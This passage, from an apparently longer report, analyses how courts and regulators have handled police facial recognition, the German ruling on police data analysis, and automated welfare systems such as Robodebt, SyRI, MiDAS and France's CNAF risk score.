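- whether the police have the power to use the technology at all, which the claimants did not dispute;
- whether its use is necessary, and whether each type of offence on the list is serious enough to justify scanning a crowd;
- whether the Met had complied with the equality duty (the claimants did argue that arbitrary deployment could fall hardest on ethnic minorities, but the judges found the point undeveloped);
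- whether deployments at major events and for protective security are lawful;
- whether officers follow the policy in practice, although the court accepted that they may have used one watchlist in two different places;
- how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, which the judges dismissed as "speculation".

The judges also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covers and how well the technology works, because neither question was relevant to whether the policy was clear enough. They excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence, saying she had taken on the role of an advocate. This is harsh, but the claimants had chosen to argue only that the rules were unclear, so they could not use evidence that the rules were excessive.

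The claimants did gain something from the case. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, the 2024 policy removed some broad watchlist categories, including victims, people at "risk of harm" and associates of others on the list. The Met also paid Thompson a settlement for what happened to him. Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal, but no result had emerged by early December 2026.

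### Expansion in London and the promised law

The Met expanded its use of facial recognition before the judgment. It scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, by Big Brother Watch's count, and in October of that year it began a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, with cameras fixed to street furniture instead of vans. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Met also reported that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the year before, but without a comparison with similar areas, this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall.

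In June 2026 the Met announced fixed facial recognition cameras for the West End and Soho. AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that the police will fail unless they can use technology to keep up with criminals. A news digest, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), lists reports that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December. In November the Met gave 100 officers a phone app that identifies a person on the spot, in a trial that Privacy International (2026) says will last six months. The High Court ruled on a policy for live cameras, so its judgment doesn't settle whether scans with the phone app are lawful.

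The government has promised a law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) closed in February 2026. The Home Office promised to respond within 12 weeks but took almost nine months. Its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), proposes a statute with specific powers and duties, and a single independent body to replace the existing oversight roles. An accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that police technologies will need independent testing for bias and that the new body could ask a court for an injunction against a force "in extreme cases". It also mentions £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

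The power to seek an injunction would be an improvement, since a watchdog could go to court without waiting for police to wrongly stop someone like Thompson. The proposed limit on deployment looks weaker. It would let police use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", but with several hundred names on a watchlist, that is true of almost any busy street.

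William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, is responsible for promoting good practice in this field. He supports the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked for details it leaves out: what the tests of necessity and proportionality will be, which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in a code of practice, and whether the new body will have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Eight days later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, which will examine whether the tools deliver the benefits that forces expect (*New inquiry*, 2026). Big Brother Watch wants a halt to new deployments until the law is in place, but no court has ordered one.

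### The German ruling on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in February 2023, in a case about software that links police databases. Police in Hesse used one such platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) identifies the supplier as Palantir, an American data analysis company. Hamburg had passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's, but its police had never used it.

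The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights group that specialises in strategic lawsuits, organised the complaints. GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* lists a journalists' union and an association of lawyers among the group's partners in the complaint against Hamburg. German law allows people to challenge a statute directly if it is likely enough to affect them, so the complainants didn't have to prove that the police had analysed their data, which nobody in Hamburg could have done. This matters a great deal for data analysis, because people can't see it happening as they might with physical surveillance.

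The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) found that the police data analysis software served a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well. The laws failed at the last stage of the proportionality test, which weighs harm against benefit. They let police combine unlimited amounts of data, including data on witnesses and other innocent people, and build a comprehensive profile of someone "with just one click". They also put no limits on the methods of analysis, so officers could have used self-learning AI to predict who was dangerous.

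The court held that the broader the analysis a law allows, the stronger the justification police need to use it. If a law allows analysis this broad, the police may use it only when specific facts point to an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. If the law restricts the data and the methods, the danger can be less specific or the interest at stake less important. If the software only does faster what officers could realistically do by hand, it may be enough that they respect the purposes for which they collected the data. A legislature that wants police to use such software every day therefore has to limit what it can do.

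The German reasoning differs sharply from the English cases in two ways. First, Hesse's police described an internal practice narrower than their law, but the court held that this was not enough. The legislature has to set the main limits itself and make the authorities publish the rest, although administrative rules can fill in details. In England, the Met won because of a policy that it had written and can rewrite. Second, the German judges assessed everything the laws permitted, even if the technology for it did not exist yet, whereas the High Court in London declined to speculate about permanent cameras when the Croydon pilot had just ended.

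The Federal Constitutional Court declared Hamburg's provision void and ordered Hamburg to pay two-thirds of the complainants' expenses. It let Hesse keep using its system until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but on much stricter terms. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and that similar offences would follow, endangering life, limb or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing, and they couldn't include data from phone taps, undercover officers or similarly intrusive sources.

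Other states used the ruling partly as a guide to writing new laws. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised a new legal basis for the state's own analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Hesse passed a replacement law that summer, and Bavaria's parliament approved its version in 2024. GFF thought Bavaria's law still gave the police too much power and filed another constitutional complaint in 2025. Each new law can take years to challenge, and the police can normally use the software in the meantime.

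### Suits over wrongful arrests in the United States

American challenges more often begin with an arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 after facial recognition software linked him to an attempted cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

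On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The judge refused, for now, to grant qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

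This is an early ruling. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone. The detective could raise immunity again once the evidence has been gathered. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, though they may find his reasoning persuasive.

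Still, the ruling may let a victim enforce an internal police rule. According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's own department already treated face matches only as leads, which could not establish a suspect's identity. Many forces have such rules, and officers sometimes ignore them. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers in Florida who treated the software's candidates as sufficient grounds for arrest. If courts elsewhere agree with Meredith, an officer who skips the investigation will risk a damages claim as well as a reprimand.

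Lawsuits over arrests that followed a face recognition search do little for anyone but the plaintiff. They challenge only the arrest, not the search, so a department that corroborates its matches can run as many searches as it likes. People whose faces the software searched without finding a match have no arrest to sue over. Damages also come late, and the officer's employer usually pays them.

### Whether courts stop the technology

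These cases mostly support the view that courts make police write better rules but seldom stop them from using a technology. South Wales Police lost but was free to fix its policy, and by November 2026 it was also using handheld facial recognition. London's police won because they had a better policy. Hesse kept its software under tighter conditions and then a new statute. Osorio's suit, if he wins, would only require officers to investigate further before making an arrest.

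Hamburg is the best counterexample. The court struck down the power before the police had used it, and the city needed a new law before it could start. The example is limited because the judges accepted that automated analysis can be lawful, and no working system had to be switched off. The conditions the court imposed on Hesse probably changed more in practice, because they took effect at once and ruled out whole categories of data and crime for a system in daily use.

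The pattern also reflects what claimants ask for. Thompson and Carlo conceded that live facial recognition could be lawful and did not argue proportionality, so their defeat is weak evidence of how an English court would rule if asked to stop police from using it. Bridges did argue proportionality and lost, but his case concerned two deployments in a trial, not a permanent network that scans millions of people a year. A proportionality claim against such a network would be stronger, though judges would still give the police some latitude.

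Discrimination is the other obvious ground for a legal challenge, but it needs better evidence than the claimants offered in 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that Black and Asian people made up almost a quarter of those whom South Wales officers scanned with handheld devices, but only 7% of the population. A court would also want to know who the officers were dealing with when they decided to scan, what reasons they recorded, and how often the software was wrong for each group, but the police hold most of that information.

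## Courts and automated welfare decisions

Benefit claimants, unlike most people scanned by police cameras, have a decision to challenge, and they can usually appeal to a tribunal without a lawyer. But the appeal only settles whether that decision was correct. A tribunal can cancel one person's debt without learning that the same formula produced thousands of others, because only the agency sees all the results.

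An agency with a faulty formula can give in to the few people who appeal and keep collecting from everyone else. To stop the formula itself, someone has to show a court the pattern, through a test case, a class action (one lawsuit on behalf of many people) or a challenge to the law behind the system.

### How Robodebt created false debts

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared people's benefit records with their tax records to find overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how it worked. The department took a person's income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain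 why. If they didn't provide enough information, the department recorded a debt, which it could take from their later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. They truthfully report no income while claiming. The department divides the correct yearly total by 26 fortnights and concludes that they earned A$1,000 in each one, including the 13 in which they earned nothing.

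If the benefit were A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplification of the real rates), a claimant with no income would be entitled to the full A$500. With the A$1,000 that averaging attributed to them, they would be entitled to only A$50. The department would therefore demand A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, from someone who owed nothing. Averaging also understates their earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't reduce the false debt because they weren't claiming then. The method is only reliable for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs.

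The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million of it.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, pointed out that the law required officials to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer included this warning. It did not mention averaging and contained a false statement that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme as the main part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

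### Why early defeats did not stop the scheme

Claimants who appealed against averaged debts often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous decisions against averaging by the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals. This tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, and each decision settled only the debt at issue. If the department thought the tribunal had misread the law, it could have appealed to the second tier, which sat in public, and from there to the Federal Court, but it did not. A Federal Court ruling would have set a precedent, and a loss there could have ended the whole scheme.

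Suing directly in the Federal Court did not necessarily solve this problem. Madeleine Masterton sued there in early 2019 with help from a legal aid office, but the department then reduced her debt to zero, which left the judge with little to decide.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined Robodebt in 2017. In his report, he criticised the way the department treated people but did not say that averaging was unlawful, and the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, used the report to defend the scheme. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had shaped the report. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog's digest of the inquiry, reports that the commission also strongly criticised the Ombudsman's office and the information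 commissioner. When an inspectorate relies on an agency for its information, ministers can end up using its report to defend that agency.

Tudge also used information about individual claimants in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, but the department kept the scheme going for almost three more years.

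### The Federal Court, the Royal Commission and two settlements

Deanna Amato, another recipient of an averaged debt, brought a second test case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had no legal basis for the debt. The Federal Court declared the debt unlawful with both sides' agreement, so the government never had to defend averaging at a trial. APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, recounts that in 2020 the government reduced every averaged debt to zero and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. Morrison had taken the proposal to Cabinet as a minister in 2015.

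A class action was already under way. The government settled it by agreeing to repay the A$751 million and pay another A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. A judge approved the deal in June 2021.

The claimants' lawyers had negotiated without much of the evidence. In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission, a key election commitment according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not disclosed in the class action. Its July 2023 report (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023) made 57 recommendations and found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the warning about the law had disappeared.

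Two members of the class action used the new documents to challenge the 2021 settlement and seek to add a claim for misfeasance in public office. The claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they knew of or ignored the likely harm. The government settled again, and the Federal Court approved the new deal on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, and covers some relatives of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. Because the case never went to trial, no court has found any official liable.

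Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which could bring them more. The last individual payments are due in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. About 125,000 people had registered for compensation by the time of the approval, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. That is fewer than a third of those who received unlawful debts. Nobody had to register for the 2021 settlement, and one objector warned that the most vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they now had to.

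The two settlements could cost the government A$660.5 million on top of the refunds, so the scheme has lost far more money than it saved. Such a loss should deter a finance ministry but probably does less to deter the people who make such decisions. Taxpayers fund the compensation, and Morrison and Tudge had both left Parliament before the second settlement.

### SyRI and the secret risk model

In the Netherlands, campaigners challenged a fraud detection system without waiting for it to produce false debts. System Risk Indication (SyRI), which had a legal basis from 2014, searched linked government records for signs of benefit, tax and labour fraud. A group of public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, would choose an area and ask the social affairs ministry to run a project there. A separate agency combined their files, replaced names with codes and ran the data through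 a risk model. The ministry then restored the names of the people or addresses the model had flagged, and its analysts decided which ones to report for investigation. The law allowed SyRI to use seventeen categories of data, including records on work, tax, housing, education, debts and health insurance.

Almost nobody could have brought an ordinary appeal against SyRI, because the government did not tell people when the model flagged them, and a flag was not a decision about their benefits. But Dutch law allows organisations to sue in the public interest, so civil rights groups and a trade union challenged the legislation itself. The UN's expert on extreme poverty supported them with a brief.

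The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found that the legislation violated Article 8, the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the government's claim that the model did not learn from data by itself. They also could not check whether the model was biased, which worried them because the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* describes the defect as a lack of transparency and control.

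Secrecy usually protects a surveillance system from lawsuits, but it hurt the government in the SyRI case because the government had to justify the system's interference with private life. The judges could rule against the government without having to find an error in the model, because nobody outside the government could check whether the model was fair and the law provided no adequate safeguard to make up for this.

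The government did not appeal. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, pressure from the case had already led Rotterdam and several other cities to stop using SyRI in 2019. The ruling is one of the clearest examples of a court stopping a system already in use. But the court did not rule out all similar systems, and in 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". It lets certain partnerships of public bodies pool and analyse personal data, mainly to fight organised crime and financial fraud. This makes it a partial successor to SyRI, with a wider range of data users but less focus on benefits. The SyRI ruling came too late to prevent the separate childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud.

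### Arkansas: home care and public notice

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home help it would fund for disabled people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously judged how much help each person needed with tasks such as bathing and dressing. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the people who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, and in 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

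The plaintiffs won on procedural grounds, and the ruling did not depend on whether the algorithm was accurate. State law requires an agency to give the public notice of a new rule before adopting it. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given adequate notice and barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly.

The department got round the ban within days. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule, which a committee of legislators approved the same week. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that ruling by five votes to two. The federal government also made it hard to go back to the old system. The newspaper quotes an email in which a federal Medicaid official told the state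 that it "may not use nurse discretion" to set hours, because the federal government had approved only the assessment method that used the algorithm.

The department later adopted a new rule through the normal process, and Griffen lifted his ban. In April 2019 the Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the department's appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* because there was nothing left to decide. Claimants who argue that an agency failed to give proper public notice don't need access to the software or an expert to explain it, so these cases can move fairly quickly. But if they win, the agency can use the software again as soon as it has followed the right procedure.

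### Michigan: a right to damages

Michigan's unemployment agency spent US$52 million on a computer system called MiDAS, which it used to find and penalise fraud automatically between 2013 and 2015. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later admitted no human had double-checked the results. In some cases MiDAS spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its weeks, which was much the same mistake as Robodebt's. The agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people and took money from their wages and tax refunds.

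The state repaid the money but resisted paying anything more. Dana Nessel had called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" when she ran for attorney general in 2018, but once elected she became the agency's lawyer and fought the victims' claim for damages up to the state supreme court (Michigan Public, 2022).

Grant Bauserman and other claimants had filed the class action in 2015. They argued that the agency had violated the state constitution by taking their property without due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the accusation first. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on the case twice:

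- In April 2019 it allowed the case to continue but limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, because claimants had only six months to give notice of a claim.
- In July 2022 it held that the claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution.

The state settled for US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared the money. They recovered more than the agency had taken from them, but they were fewer than one in ten of those it had wrongly accused, mainly because of the six-month deadline. Such a deadline is particularly harsh when a computer system is at fault, because people may need more than six months to learn that thousands of others got the same letter.

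The 2022 ruling will probably matter more than the money. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains that people can now, in most circumstances, seek compensation when a state officer violates their rights under Michigan's constitution. The ruling applies to any agency and any software. Michigan claimants can make an agency pay for harm it has already done, whereas a claimant who wins on public notice in Arkansas gets a better procedure.

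### The French risk score

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, scores claimants to help its inspectors decide whose files to check. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group, says the system analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores every month. A low income, unemployment or a disability benefit can raise a score. CNAF calls the model a decision aid, and inspectors still carry out the checks.

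Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They argue that the scoring breaks data protection law and discriminates against poor people. According to the English version of the complaint (Amnesty International, 2024), they first asked CNAF's director to withdraw the system. French law treats an agency's silence as a refusal, and they challenged that refusal, so they didn't need a claimant who had received a wrong decision.

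The claimants' evidence improved during the case. France's official rights ombudsman told the court in October 2025 that the system was discriminatory, according to La Quadrature du Net, and the claimants obtained a CNAF study that they say admits discriminatory effects. Ten more organisations joined the case. In January 2026 CNAF published the source code of the version it was using, after previously refusing to.

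However, this version was new. CNAF had replaced its 2018 model that same month, and in a February brief La Quadrature du Net was still asking for the code of the old model, which was in use at the time of the refusal. If the judges rule against only the old model, CNAF can reply that it no longer uses it. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling had emerged by early December.

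According to minutes CNAF published, the ethics group that advises it warned in November 2025 that a court could treat the score as an automated decision, even with a person involved, if the score determines the outcome. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of a German credit score in 2023. If the Conseil d'État followed that reasoning, an agency could no longer avoid the restriction just by having an inspector open the file. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across the EU.

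According to the same minutes, the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention, has encouraged governments since 2017 to drop such targeting models. The obvious alternative is to pick files at random. Some members of parliament proposed this for cases with no sign of fraud, in an amendment on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. Random checks treat people equally but would probably find fewer overpayments for the same work, and inspectors would question more people who had done nothing wrong.

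Banning the score would still leave officials free to choose whom to investigate. CNAF also checks files after tip-offs from other public bodies. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net began a second case, about checks that the police request. The group says the police request several thousand a year, and that an officer only has to suspect someone of claiming unlawfully. It had earlier documented such checks on people arrested at a protest.

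### Which systems used machine learning

Only the French score clearly uses machine learning. It is a fairly simple statistical model whose weights come from the results of earlier checks. Robodebt, the Arkansas algorithm and the automatic fraud findings in Michigan applied fixed rules. The Dutch government said SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but it never let the judges check this.

A recital of the EU's AI Act says the Act's definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European benefits office that copied Australia's Robodebt system would therefore probably escape the Act's high-risk duties, although data protection law would still apply. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making handles this better because it covers automated systems whether or not they use AI.

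The type of system also affects what claimants have to prove. Someone with a false Robodebt could disprove it with payslips, and a lawyer could explain the error to a judge in a few minutes. A French claimant can't disprove a risk score like this, because a high score only means that people with similar records were more often overpaid. To show discrimination, the claimant needs the agency's own data on how the model treats whole groups. Courts may therefore handle machine learning less well than their record in the fixed-rule cases suggests.

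### How late the courts acted

| System | Start of use | First known warning | Main ruling | People affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | Late 2014, government lawyers | November 2019, by consent | About 433,000 | Debts cancelled and refunded; A$112 million, then up to A$548.5 million |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 (legal basis) | 2014, the Council of State, which advises on new laws | February 2020 | Unknown | Legislation set aside, use stopped |
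| Home-care algorithm, Arkansas | 2016 | 2017, temporary court order | May 2018 | No total; claimants alleged an average cut of 43% | Ban until the agency adopted a proper rule |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013 | 2015, lawsuit | July 2022 | About 40,000 | Refunds; US$20 million for about 3,000 people |
| Risk score, France | 2010 | 2017, Council of Europe advice on such models | None by early December 2026 | More than 32 million people's data | None so far |

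In Arkansas, the main ruling came about two years after the system was first used. It took four years in Australia, more than five in the Netherlands and nine in Michigan. In France, claimants are still waiting for one after sixteen years. Michigan had stopped its automatic fraud findings seven years before the court confirmed that victims could seek damages.

In Australia, the Netherlands and France, most of this time passed before anyone brought a suitable case, so faster judges would have helped only a little. Robodebt had been running for more than three years when Masterton sued, but the government then conceded within ten months. The French score had been in use for fourteen years before the challenge began. Resolving these disputes sooner would have required claimants to learn earlier how the systems worked, and Australia's department to appeal its tribunal defeats or accept them for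 everyone. In Michigan, by contrast, claimants sued within two years and the state then fought them for seven.

The Arkansas ruling was the quickest and the easiest to get round. Griffen only had to decide whether the state had told the public about its rule, and the department had a replacement rule within a week. The Dutch judges took about two years to examine whether SyRI was justified at all, and the government accepted the result. A temporary order can protect claimants while a case is heard, as it did in Arkansas, but judges usually want evidence that the claimants are likely to win, which is hard to provide when the agency keeps the system secret.

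These five cases probably make the courts look faster than they are. Each system affected enough people, or alarmed enough campaigners, that someone took on years of litigation. A formula that wrongly takes A$200 from each of a few hundred people may never come before a judge who can rule on more than a single debt.

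## Data protection authorities, ombudsmen and inspectors general

An inspectorate can start an investigation without a lawsuit, because of a tip, a newspaper story or its own suspicions. It can therefore examine systems whose victims lost too little money to go to court or never learned that software was involved. It can also find evidence that a court would not see, because judges mostly work from what the two sides give them, while a data protection authority can typically enter an agency's offices, demand its files and question its staff.

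These bodies differ in what they can do with their findings. In the EU, a data protection authority can order an agency to stop using personal data or to delete it, and can fine the agency if national law allows. An ombudsman can usually only recommend changes. National auditors report to parliament and depend on its members to press ministers. American inspectors general work inside the agency they examine and have access to its records, but can't give it orders. All of these bodies depend on funding from the state they inspect, and some of their heads are easy to dismiss.

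### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly pursued parents who had claimed a childcare allowance from its benefits department. Parents who could not account for a small part of their costs could lose the whole allowance, so some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in early 2021.

The department had used a risk model since 2013 to choose which applications to check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister, describes how it worked:

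1. Each month, a self-learning algorithm scored every application on dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate the risk of a mistake.
2. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to an employee.
3. The employee reviewed each one by hand before the department made a decision.

From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, while someone with only a foreign nationality could get a higher score.

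Foreigners qualify for the allowance only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so the department had a reason to consider nationality. But citizenship is a poor guide to lawful residence. A Polish nurse registered in Utrecht is as eligible as her Dutch neighbour, yet the model could rate her as a higher risk. The authority pointed out that a better indicator would have grouped citizens with everyone else who has a right to live in the country. The department's use of nationality was discriminatory. It was also unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, because this less intrusive option existed.

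At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected only about 3,000 in this period, from a scheme that paid more than half a million households a year, so it can't explain everything that went wrong. Staff also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud. In 2014, after one sign of possible fraud, they requested data on all of the roughly 6,000 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, including any who were also Dutch. The department also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need.

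The authority fined the minister €2.75 million for these three practices, more than four years after it first heard about the problem:

- **August 2012:** The authority's predecessor advises the government to stop recording second nationalities unnecessarily.
- **April 2017:** The authority receives a tip about the benefits department.
- **July 2017:** The head of the tax office tells the authority that the department has no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and doesn't use nationality to pick them for extra checks.
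- **October 2018:** The department removes nationality from the risk model.
- **April 2019:** The head of the benefits department admits that the 2017 statements were incorrect or incomplete.
- **September 2019:** The authority formally demands information after extending a July deadline three times.
- **July 2020:** The authority completes its report.
- **November 2021:** It imposes the fine.

The wrong answers misled the investigators for up to 21 months, and the model went on using nationality for about 15 of those months. A power to demand files is much less useful when the inspectorate doesn't know which files exist. In the Robodebt case, Australia's Ombudsman similarly relied on officials who were misleading him.

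The investigation may still have done some good. The department began deleting the second nationalities in the summer of 2019, soon after it corrected its statements, and finished two weeks before the authority completed its report. All three practices had ended before the authority imposed the fine, so the fine did not stop any of them.

Other institutions did no better. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) summarises a parliamentary inquiry, which found that the National Ombudsman and others had pointed out problems with the benefits law, but the government had not taken them seriously. The inquiry also blamed the Council of State, in its role as the highest administrative court, for approving the all-or-nothing repayments for years.

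The authority acted even later on the tax office's fraud blacklist, a separate system with about 270,000 names. The news organisations Trouw and RTL Nieuws revealed it in 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021). The list had existed since 2013 and a precursor since 2001. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that managers had instructed staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk. DutchNews.nl (2025) later reported that donations to mosques could count too. The tax office stopped using the list as soon as it became public, and the authority fined it €3.7 million two years later (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

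### Regulators and police facial recognition

Clearview AI, an American company, sells access to a database of billions of photos that it copied from websites without the consent of the people pictured. When an officer uploads a photo of a face, the software finds other photos of the same person and links to the pages where they appeared.

Canada's federal police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), bought two Clearview licences in October 2019 and also used free trial accounts. The RCMP first told the privacy commissioner, wrongly, that it was not using Clearview. It later said it had made limited use of the product, mainly to identify and rescue sexually abused children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) found hundreds of searches through at least 19 accounts, and the RCMP could not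 satisfactorily account for the vast majority of them. The RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021) replied that the force had counted investigations while Clearview had counted every search. This may explain the different totals, but a police force should also be able to show what each search was for.

The commissioner concluded that a federal body breaks the Privacy Act if it collects personal information from a company that obtained it unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that it could not reasonably be required to check whether its private partners obeyed the law. That argument is much weaker for a company whose whole product is a database of copied photos than for an informant who phones in a tip, where it would be reasonable. The force nonetheless accepted all the commissioner's recommendations and set up a programme to vet new technologies.

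The RCMP stopped using Clearview in July 2020, eleven months before the commissioner's report, because the company left Canada. The commissioner and three provincial regulators were investigating the company at the time, and their pressure on it probably did more to end the RCMP's use of Clearview than the later finding against the police.

Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, could issue fines and orders as well as recommendations. Its *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app* announced a fine of 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) against the police for using Clearview. IMY also ordered the police to train their staff, to notify the people whose data they had sent to Clearview where confidentiality rules allowed, and to make sure as far as possible that Clearview erased the data. The police could not force Clearview, an American company, to delete anything. According to Kapadia's *Sweden’s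 Authority for Privacy Protection Levies Fine Against Swedish Police Authority*, the police had used the software only briefly before press reports prompted the investigation. The practice had therefore probably stopped before the decision in February 2021, and the orders dealt mainly with its consequences.

The Austrian case was about the police's own database. In March 2023 officers photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and later used facial recognition to compare his picture with more than 600,000 others. The match led to a criminal investigation, which ended without any finding of wrongdoing. He learned how the police had identified him only when he asked to see his data. The digital rights group epicenter.works then complained on his behalf and announced the result in July 2026 in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*.

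The police had relied on a general power to compare identification data, which parliament had written with fingerprints in mind. The data protection authority ruled that this power was not a valid legal basis. EU law requires a clear and specific one for such sensitive data, and the safeguards have to be in the law, not just in internal police procedures. The German constitutional court reasoned similarly about Hesse. This reasoning would have been a serious problem for London's Met, which relies on its own policy.

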